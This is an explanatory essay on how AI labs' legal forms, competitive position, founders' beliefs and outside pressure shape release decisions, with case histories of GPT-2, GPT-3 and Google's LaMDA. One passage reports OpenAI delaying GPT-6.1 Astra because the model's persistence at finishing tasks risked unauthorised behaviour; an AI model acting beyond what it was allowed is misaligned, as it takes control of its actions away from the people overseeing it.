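# How AI labs with different ownership and governance decide when and how openly to release their models

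## Who controls the labs, what a release is, and five explanations of caution

AI labs are organisations that train large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. The lab then decides who else may use the model, how soon, and whether outsiders get the weights. In the United States, home to most of the best-known labs, that decision falls largely to the companies. Experts interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) said society relies heavily on AI executives to judge the risks of their own products.

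Labs have used this freedom in different ways. OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. Meta put the weights of its Llama models online for outsiders to download. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that only selected partners would get Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. These companies also differ in their ownership and their directors' legal duties. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Meta is an ordinary listed company controlled by its founder. Ownership and legal duties may explain the differences in release, and founders, lawyers and two state attorneys general have worked extensively on corporate structures on the assumption that they do. Testing that assumption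 takes some preparation because the labs also differ in many other ways.

### The range of release

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts generative systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. A fully closed system stays inside the developer, which may not announce that it exists. Gradual or staged release comes next. Hosted access lets people use the model through the developer's web page or app, and application programming interface (API) access lets outside software send it queries. Downloadable models come with their weights. A fully open system also includes everything else an outsider would need to study or rebuild it, including the training data.

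Two adjustments make the scale easier to apply to later decisions. The first is to treat staged release as a matter of timing, which can apply at any level of access. A lab publishes a small version before a large one, or admits one group of users before another, and leaves time between the steps to study the effects. The second is to group web pages and APIs together as "hosted access", since the model sits on the developer's servers in both cases and the difference matters little for control. Who may sign up matters more, so hosted access that a lab limits to chosen organisations or vetted users counts as a restricted release. The range then runs from internal use, through restricted release and general hosted access, to open weights.

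The closed end of the release range has gained more stages since Solaiman wrote. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, in which staff train and test a model inside sealed computing environments, from internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work, and from external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and some models may never go beyond internal deployment. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Axios, describes a debate among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic about whether to keep future models inside the labs. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk, so internal use, which outsiders know least about, should not be treated as the safe end of the range.

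At the other end, open weights differ from every other kind of release because the developer loses control of the model. As long as a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor its use, limit queries, add filters, close accounts, or switch the model off. Once the weights are out, anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy that they can pass on, run unmonitored, and strip of its safety controls, which Solaiman notes is easier with a downloadable model. The developer can forbid certain uses in a licence or later take the file down, but neither step gives it control over the copies already made. Giving the file only to approved researchers doesn't help much either, because people share files with colleagues. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, so that it could release the model in stages, but the weights leaked twelve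 days later.

A lab that hosts its model can withdraw access, but it can't undo what users have already done. If somebody used the model to write a working computer virus last week, closing the account today does not retrieve the virus. Attackers can also achieve some of their aims with queries alone. But a lab that starts with hosted access can still publish the weights a year later, whereas it can't take back weights it has already published. A developer unsure how dangerous its model is therefore has a reason to start with limited access, whatever its view of openness in general.

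A narrow release may still be the wrong choice. Solaiman treats the choice as a tension between controlling misuse and concentrating power, since open systems let far more people audit and study a model, while closed ones leave a few rich companies in charge of the technology. Below, "caution" describes only conduct, so a critic of closed labs could accept every classification and still regret most of the decisions.

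### Legal forms and the power to stop a release

The five American-owned developers most important to this comparison have taken the following organizational forms over time. "Ordinary duties" means the duties of care and loyalty that directors of a business corporation owe to the company and its shareholders.

| Lab and period | Legal form and control | Who can lawfully stop a release | What the directors owe |
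|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015–2019 | Nonprofit | Its managers and board | Loyalty to the charitable mission; there are no shareholders |
| OpenAI, 2019 – October 2025 | Capped-profit subsidiary (investors' returns had a ceiling) under the nonprofit | Managers; the nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's directors still owe loyalty to the mission |
| OpenAI, since 28 October 2025 | Public benefit corporation under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Managers; the corporation's board; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | A balance of interests in general; on safety and security, the mission alone |
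| Anthropic, 2021 – November 2026 | Private public benefit corporation; Long-Term Benefit Trust added in 2023 | Managers; the board | A balance between shareholders, people affected and the public purpose |
| Anthropic, since 19 November 2026 | The same, now listed; founders hold 50.1% of the general vote | Managers; the board; the Trust indirectly, by replacing directors | The same balance |
| Google DeepMind, since 2014 | Google subsidiary, under the listed company Alphabet since 2015; founders hold most votes | Google's and Alphabet's managers; Alphabet's board | Ordinary duties |
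| Meta, since 2012 | Listed company; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | Zuckerberg as chief executive; the board | Ordinary duties |
| xAI, 2023–2024 | Private benefit corporation in Nevada, under Elon Musk | Musk; the board | A balance that includes a public benefit |
| xAI, since 2024 | Ordinary company; part of SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX listed later that year | Musk; the board | Ordinary duties |

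In every row, the managers can lawfully hold a model back, and the board can order them to. The forms differ in whether anyone can stop a release the chief executive wants, and in how hard that would be.

OpenAI has the most direct arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all directors of the public benefit corporation and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also intervene in a single release. Delaware's attorney general obtained a condition, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, that lets the committee halt a model "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore be stricter than OpenAI's safety framework, the published rules on what tests and safeguards a model needs. The directors also have an unusual duty under Clause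 8 of the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). On safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.

How much of this works in practice is disputed. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. There is now a little evidence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reports testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused further delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. But the public does not know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what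 worried the committee. And if the committee met no pushback, its power has not yet been tested against a chief executive who objects.

The same campaigners found no sign that the committee's part-time members had dedicated staff. They also pointed to the overlap between the Foundation's board and the corporation's. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not also sit on the corporation's board. Ten months later, Kolter was still the only one, and every other Foundation director sat on the board they were supposed to oversee.

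The only open test of strength came under the earlier structure, in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board used its legal right to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days he was back and most of the board was leaving. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the whole restructuring effort to that episode. The dispute was not about one release, so it provides little direct evidence about caution, but it does show that staff and investors can defeat a formal power without changing the charter.

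Anthropic's arrangement is less direct. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and it has no described right to veto a model. To stop a release, the trustees would have to work through the directors they elected or replace them.

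Even the Trust's board majority is weaker than it looks. NPR counts four of seven seats for the Trust. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* adds that the Trust elects three directors but only nominates the seventh, whose appointment or removal needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, will sit on that committee. All seven co-founders, acting together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can also abolish the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces this way to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold a model for a few more months of tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read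 the prospectus the same way.

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, the founders' power comes from dual-class shares, which give some holders more votes than others. The board could legally overrule a founder on a release, but the founder could then vote the directors out. Alphabet is a partial exception because Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes and neither is chief executive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, groups Anthropic's new share classes with these. The structures are similar, but Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk alone, while at Anthropic a majority of seven people directs the founders' vote.

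The duties in the last column of the table leave directors wide discretion over when to release a model. Delaware's courts defer to the directors of ordinary companies, so Alphabet's board can delay a model on safety grounds if it honestly thinks a scandal would cost the company more than the delay would. A public benefit corporation has even more room to wait, and Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. But the law hardly ever requires a public benefit corporation to do so. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet the balancing duty with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders with a sufficient holding can sue to enforce that duty, which excludes the public that the company's purpose is meant to serve.

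OpenAI's mission-only rule is the exception, at least on paper, because it requires directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests on safety questions, while Anthropic's directors must give those interests some weight. Outsiders cannot tell how broadly the rule applies because OpenAI has not published how it decides what counts as a "safety and security" issue.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

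If legal form explains caution, a lab's conduct should change when its form changes. OpenAI should have become less careful after 2019, when it took on investors, and perhaps more careful on safety questions after October 2025, when the attorneys general wrote the mission-only rule into its charter. Labs where someone without a financial stake can block a release should hold back more than labs without such a person. There should also be evidence of that person's work, such as Kolter's testimony. If the written rules are what matter, OpenAI should have been more cautious than Anthropic since October 2025, contrary to the two companies' reputations.

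A simpler explanation is competitive position, meaning where a lab stands against its rivals in capability and in the market. A leading lab loses little by waiting a month because its customers cannot get anything better elsewhere, while a lab that is behind loses ground every week and may find that giving away the weights is its cheapest way to win users. On this view, leaders delay and restrict releases, challengers release early and openly, and a lab changes its behaviour soon after it takes or loses the lead, regardless of its charter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay Mythos, but added: "But this was at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack." Gadinis is an outsider interpreting Anthropic's motives, but his view fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, which is that Anthropic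 does not intend to slow the pace of development on its own and wants the whole industry to do it together.

The third possible explanation is what the founders believe. Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have warned about catastrophic risk ever since, and they might have held back the same models under any corporate form. If beliefs drive release decisions, a lab's conduct should survive a change of corporate form but shift when a founder leaves or has a change of mind. The belief has to be on record before the decision, or it is only inferred from the conduct it is supposed to explain. Beliefs are also hard to separate from legal form, because founders choose the form and then run the company through it. Anthropic's prospectus describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which makes their convictions part of the structure. Fan and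 Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* discusses Musk's conflicts of interest at xAI under a separate heading from the company's corporate governance. At Anthropic, the founders' beliefs and the legal form will eventually be separate, because when most of the founders have gone, their special share lapses and the Trust will have the largest say.

Labs may instead be responding mostly to how dangerous each model is, holding back one that can break into banks but not one that writes slightly better emails. If so, caution should depend on the results of safety tests and very little on who ran them. Two labs with equally dangerous models should act alike, and a single lab should restrict its dangerous models while releasing its harmless ones. Labs themselves usually give this explanation, but it is hard to separate from competitive position, because the lab with the most capable model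 generally has the most dangerous one too. The best test comes a few months later, when a rival reaches the same capability without being alone in the lead. If danger determines caution, the second lab should hesitate about as long as the first did.

The last explanation is outside pressure from governments, courts, the press and the threat of liability. If it is right, labs of every legal form should become more cautious at about the same time, after an incident or before a hearing or a new law. They should also be most cautious about whatever an authority can punish. For instance, California's AI safety law, SB 53, exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks the governance framework it published to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain objects that this framework is narrower than OpenAI's older, voluntary one. A lab that responds mainly to pressure would be likely to keep its enforceable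 promises and neglect its voluntary ones.

Most single decisions fit several of these explanations at once. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. This suggests that OpenAI delayed the model because it was dangerous. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over misuse. OpenAI was also one of the front-runners, and a public benefit corporation with a rule that safety decisions consider only its mission. People who favour different explanations could therefore each cite this decision as support.

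### Why changes within one lab tell more

Comparing labs does not isolate the effect of legal form, because the labs also differ in other ways. Solaiman's survey found that the most open systems came from groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience, while large companies, especially Google and DeepMind, kept their powerful models closed. Legal form could explain this difference, since EleutherAI was a volunteer collective and Google was a listed company. But EleutherAI was also founded on a belief in openness, its models were smaller and less capable, and it had no products to protect. Four of the five explanations predict the same difference, and with only a handful of labs there is no way to adjust for the other three when testing legal form.

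Comparing a lab with its own past removes some of these differences. If Meta publishes weights one year and withholds them another, while the same founder holds the same majority of votes, its share structure cannot explain the change. The structure may still have made the change possible by leaving nobody in a position to object. Similarly, if a lab goes from nonprofit to capped-profit to public benefit corporation and releases its models in much the same way throughout, its history gives little support to the idea that legal form matters.

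One problem with comparing two decisions by the same lab is that models became more dangerous and governments more attentive over these years. A lab that grew more careful between 2023 and 2026 may only have changed along with everybody else. Comparing it with other labs over the same period can help show whether it did. If they all changed together, the cause is probably something they shared. If only one changed, a cause specific to that lab is worth looking for.

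The other problem is that labs do not change form at random. The Fletcher School at Tufts University recounts that OpenAI's investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit. The pressure to convert came from the need for capital, which is a matter of competitive position. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the attorneys general then refused the original plan, which would have reduced the nonprofit to a minority shareholder that made grants. So when a lab's conduct and form change together, something else may have caused both changes. A form can also stay the same on paper while the people inside it are replaced, as happened to OpenAI's board in 2023, so "unchanged form" has to mean unchanged rules, with any change of personnel noted separately.

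### How to class a decision and a lab

A decision counts as cautious if the developer delayed a model, or gave narrower access to it than it could have, and cited safety or social harm as a reason at the time. The reason may appear in a public statement or in internal documents from that period that became public later.

To count as cautious, a lab must release a model later or less openly than it readily could have. The best guide to what it could have done is how it released its previous model, or what its rivals were doing in the same months. Keeping the weights private is not enough, because a company that sells access to its model has strong commercial reasons to do that anyway, and hosted access has been the normal way to sell a model for years. A delay for lack of chips does not count, and neither does a filter on a product that anyone can sign up for. A pause in training counts if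 the lab gave a safety reason and the pause pushed back a model. By this test, Anthropic was cautious when it restricted the original Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026, but putting Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, on general sale on 9 June was an ordinary hosted release.

Labs often have mixed motives. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons for withholding the same materials, and a lab that mentions only misuse may have all three in mind. The classification records what a lab did and what it said. The five explanations address whether the stated reason actually drove the decision, so the definition should not assume an answer.

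A lab is a challenger if it was behind the leaders in capability or market share when it made the decision, and a leader if it was behind in neither. The classification depends on the date, because positions change within months, and on the market the model was meant for, because a company can dominate internet search and still be a challenger in chatbots. Rankings and sales figures from the period are better evidence than a lab's later account of its position. But if documents show that managers believed they were ahead or behind, that belief is worth recording because they acted on it.

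Press descriptions can leave a lab's competitive position unclear. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls OpenAI and Anthropic "the two leading AI startups", which doesn't show where they stand against Google, since Google is not a startup. When a lab's position is in doubt, it is best marked as unclear, and the release decision should not count as evidence for or against competitive position as an explanation of caution.

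## 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI was still an ordinary nonprofit when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model predicted the next word of a text, and by repeating this it could continue a prompt for a page or more. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages collected from links that Reddit users had voted up. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. But it set records on several language tests without being trained for them, and OpenAI considered the quality of its writing unprecedented.

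Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, recalls in *Import AI 375* (2024) that a lab with a result like this would normally have published the paper, code and model together. In February, OpenAI instead published the paper with a small version of the model, and it took until November to release the rest. This was a clear case of release caution, because OpenAI could have published everything at once but waited, citing possible social harm.

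### Four releases in nine months

The February version had 124 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the full model. (OpenAI at first reported 117 million.) OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It had in mind misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing.

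OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It called its release decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not promise to publish the larger versions.

In May OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters and named its approach "staged release". It also began sharing the two larger models privately with partners in AI and security research. OpenAI argued that the 355-million version was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and that many others could already train something similar. It had also considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size of model, evidence of real-world use, demand for beneficial uses,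 and how soon others might publish a copy. OpenAI set no thresholds for any of these factors, so outsiders could not have determined what would stop the release.

The 774-million version followed in August, after three more months of research with partners. In some of that research, readers found machine-written articles so believable that OpenAI said, in the post announcing the release, that the results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". OpenAI now planned to publish the full model in a few months unless a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, gave it a reason not to.

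On 5 November OpenAI published the full model with its code and weights. It wanted to help people detect text generated by GPT-2, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had already released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 any longer would have offered little protection. OpenAI said it had nonetheless continued with its "original staged release plan" to give the community a test case of the whole process.

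### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. In one group of readers, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The researchers wanted to imitate a disinformation campaign, so a person generated the samples and chose which ones readers saw. The 72% therefore reflects GPT-2 with a person choosing its output, which is the more realistic threat but a weaker test of the model on its own.

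Cornell's researchers also asked people to rate the credibility of output from different model sizes on a 10-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small gain at the last step as a reason to release the full model. That gain was 0.19 points over the 774-million version, which OpenAI had published three months earlier, but the gain over the 355-million version was 0.84. Staged release has a general weakness in that every step can look minor, even when the total gain is large, if a lab judges each model against the last one it published.

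OpenAI also tried to build software that would recognise GPT-2's writing. It further trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish the full model's output from ordinary web pages. The resulting detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector were wrong 5% of the time in both directions, then out of 10,000 articles it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged articles would be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten articles for every hundred it flagged correctly.

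OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and it expected this trend to continue. It published its detector although it knew this would help people evade detection, and it recommended combining such tools with human judgement and data about where a text came from. Automatic detection was therefore not good enough by OpenAI's own standard when it released the full model.

The evidence on misuse was also mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on chosen texts) for four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They showed that it could generate propaganda for these positions. In its own monitoring, OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.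 It had also not yet published the full model, so it was monitoring the use of smaller ones and learned less about what people would do with the model it was most worried about.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Several developers also held their models back. Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for language models, decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of Grover, a system that writes news articles. The startup AI21 Labs published only a medium-sized version of its text generator. A university, a research institute and two companies thus made roughly the same choice as OpenAI within a few months without needing the same kind of charter, though they may have been following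 OpenAI's example or reacting to the same fears.

Voluntary restraint like this lasts only as long as everyone who could replicate the model also holds back. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated GPT-2 in August.

### Publicity, reproducibility and a danger that came late

The decision was very unpopular among researchers. Clark remembers people calling it strange marketing for a trinket and a violation of academic norms and the "open" in OpenAI's name. He also remembers them saying it was the work of young people who did not understand the world they were making claims about.

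It is hard to tell whether publicity was a motive. Withholding the model brought OpenAI attention, and OpenAI announced the decision 25 days before it unveiled a new company designed to attract investors. But it had no product to advertise, and it later gave the full model away. Clark says the team was fascinated by the technology and thought it might mark a real change in what AI could do. He is not a neutral witness, but the rest of his account is quite critical of the decision.

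Critics complained that nobody could check OpenAI's results without the code and training details. Several groups replicated the model within six months, but building something about as good as GPT-2 didn't let them verify what OpenAI had reported about its own model. Withholding the materials therefore obstructed scientific checking more than it stopped determined imitators, which is roughly the opposite of what OpenAI wanted.

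OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model had some support outside the lab. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse their models. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, mainly because that side had received little thoughtful input, though it did not claim to know which side was right.

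Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that every harm on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out much later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thinks the team went wrong by imagining how a group as skilled as OpenAI would misuse the model. In practice, misuse spread once simple interfaces let anyone use the models. In his view, the most disruptive use so far was the mass production of low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI hadn't listed. He also regrets that OpenAI ran so few experiments before making its claims. It had compared synthetic news with real news but had not tested whether GPT-2 could impersonate people.

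Clark even suspects that withholding the model led to more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. No one can check this, because some groups would have built similar models anyway. His point about cost is stronger. Starting from a public estimate, he puts the cost of training GPT-2 at no more than about $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 five years later. With costs falling that fast, OpenAI could only delay the spread of such models.

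OpenAI's main defence of the staged release would hold even if GPT-2 was not very dangerous. It said in August 2019 that the problems of large models would grow over time, and in November that it hoped its test case would be useful to developers of more powerful ones. The argument is reasonable, since a lab that wants to learn how to release a dangerous model slowly should probably practise on a fairly harmless one. But it makes the decision difficult to criticise, because the absence of harm can't count against a rehearsal. It would be fairer to judge the rehearsal by whether it produced a procedure that others could trust.

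The results were modest by that test. OpenAI chose its own research partners and decided what their findings meant. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford-led report, accepts that staged release could allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. But it proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly because auditors may otherwise fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results.

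OpenAI's view of the episode later changed. In a 2025 statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company gave GPT-2 as an example of a period in which it had treated its systems with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later became OpenAI's head of policy research, disagreed in public, as *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports. According to The Decoder's summary, Brundage argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the philosophy that OpenAI now presented as a correction, which is to release systems step by step and learn from each one. The documents from May 2019 onwards support him. The February announcement is more ambiguous, because OpenAI had not yet said that further steps would follow.

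### The capped-profit company and the "original plan"

OpenAI changed its legal form between the first and second stages of the release. On 11 March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company that took over most of its staff (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and talented people, and no existing legal structure seemed to let it raise that much while still serving its mission. Vice cited a Wired report that the purpose of the change was to compete with groups such as Google DeepMind.

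The cap allowed the first investors to receive up to 100 times what they put in, so in TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the limit applied. In exchange, investors and employees had to sign an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came before their financial interests. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. TechCrunch also suggested that OpenAI might become less open.

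TechCrunch's worry did not come true for GPT-2. In the eight months after the change, OpenAI published the weights of three successively larger versions, ending with the full model, which was the obvious one to keep if investors wanted valuable technology held back for sale. OpenAI also went through the remaining stages without skipping any, even after others had released larger models. There is no sign that taking on investors made OpenAI more secretive or less patient with this model.

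It is harder to show that a plan made by the nonprofit survived the change to a capped-profit company. The February announcement contained no stages and no commitment to publish a larger version of the model, and OpenAI first described the policy publicly in May, nearly two months after it had created the company. Staff may well have had further releases in mind from the start, but the only public evidence that the plan predated the company is OpenAI's own reference in November to its "original staged release plan."

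The new form had also changed very little by then. The nonprofit's board was still in charge, and OpenAI said its day-to-day work would stay the same. Four people, Brundage, Clark, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, helped write both the February announcement and the May update. The first investors included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the nonprofit's board. The deal with Microsoft came later, as Irpan notes in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020). None of this rules out the view that investors gradually reshape a lab, since eight months may have been too short for that to happen.

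A more basic limitation is that OpenAI had almost no commercial rivals in text generation. It had about 100 employees and said it was concentrating on new technology instead of commercial products. Waiting until November lost it no customers, and publishing the weights lost it no sales. A charter or a board matters most when a lab's mission conflicts with its commercial interests, and in 2019 OpenAI's hardly did. The GPT-2 release therefore shows that OpenAI could change its legal form and stay cautious when caution required little commercial sacrifice, but not whether the nonprofit's control would have held against real commercial pressure.

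Outside pressure can't explain OpenAI's caution, because critics were mostly demanding that it release the model sooner. OpenAI's technical lead may have mattered, since the company relaxed as others caught up, but its stated reason was that withholding a model prevented less harm when more groups could build one. The best-documented explanation is what OpenAI's leaders already believed. Nearly a year before announcing GPT-2, they wrote in the Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce their "traditional publishing in the future", and they cited that passage when they withheld the model.

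After March 2019, however, the new company also had a legal duty to serve the Charter, so from then on OpenAI's beliefs and its legal form favored the same decisions. OpenAI later stopped releasing the weights of its language models. GPT-3, which followed in 2020, was available only through an API. When chief operating officer Brad Lightcap announced plans for an open language model in 2025, he called it "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

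## 2020 to 2022: Google and Anthropic hold chatbots back, OpenAI launches ChatGPT

OpenAI never offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, as a public download. The model had more than 173 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. From 11 June 2020, people could use it only through OpenAI's API, and only if OpenAI accepted their application. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, described the API as the organisation's first commercial product. OpenAI already had its capped-profit structure when it put the full GPT-2 online seven months earlier, so that structure can't explain the switch by itself, though OpenAI may not have had anything worth selling until 2020.

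### GPT-3 and the case for an API

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights. Revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used downloaded weights. OpenAI also found it hard to predict what people would do with the models, so it thought it safer to be able to change who had access.

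All three reasons favour hosting, so the choice to host doesn't show which of them mattered. OpenAI's treatment of would-be customers is more informative. It opened the API as a private beta, saying it couldn't anticipate every consequence of the technology, and by September it had received tens of thousands of applications. Developers who got in still had to pass a review before launching a product. OpenAI asked them how risky and open-ended the product was and who would use it. It considered tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt "especially susceptible to misuse", and suggested keeping a person in the loop, filtering the output or limiting its length.

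A company that cared only about revenue would have had little reason to screen customers this closely, so the private beta and the reviews count as caution about release. Keeping the weights private doesn't. The private beta may also have had a practical motive, because a lab launching its first product may not be able to serve everyone at once.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, discussed deliberate misuse and bias, and warned that people would find the model's text harder to distinguish from human writing. OpenAI had raised most of these concerns about GPT-2 and had published that model anyway. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Licensing the model to one large partner is compatible with controlling misuse, but it is easier to explain as a business decision.

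*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described how OpenAI had trained its models to do what users asked, and warned that such training also made models easier to misuse. The paper favoured controlled access, which lets a developer monitor users, limit how much text they generate and cut off abusers. But it also objected that most people would have no access to the best technology if only a few organisations could use it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, was consistent with both positions because it ran on OpenAI's servers and was open to everyone.

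### Google keeps Meena and LaMDA inside

Google had its own chatbot well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started it as a side project in about 2018 and called it Meena. Google first described it publicly in a 2020 research paper. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design behind modern language models, joined the project. The team then trained the model with more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA.

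The team repeatedly asked Google to give outside researchers access to the model, to build it into Google Assistant, and later to put up a public demonstration, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023. Google tested LaMDA in Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, but went no further.

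Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020, said the Meena team would have accepted a limited release like OpenAI's. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the safety and fairness principles the company had adopted in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract. Some staff also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had kept it from wider release for various reasons over the years.

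In May 2021 Google showed the public two prerecorded conversations with LaMDA, which spoke as Pluto in one and as a paper aeroplane in the other. Google considered releasing a version a year later. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, said the company dropped the idea when his claims began to cause controversy internally. His account may be biased by his dispute with Google, which fired him and said his concerns had no merit.

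Current and former employees also described a commercial motive. Years of public arguments over AI had made executives wary that a chatbot might hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising business, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A chatbot that invents answers is especially embarrassing for a company that people trust for information. Google said it had to be more thoughtful than smaller startups.

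The refusals still count as caution under the definition used here, because managers cited safety and OpenAI was already giving outsiders access to a comparable model. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-2, because OpenAI publicly explained that decision the same day, whereas most of what is known about Google's reasons comes from people who spoke to reporters in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the refusals look like either a blunder or good judgement. In 2021 two Google vice presidents wrote that minimising the risks of technologies like LaMDA was their highest priority, but they did not explain why any particular release had failed review.

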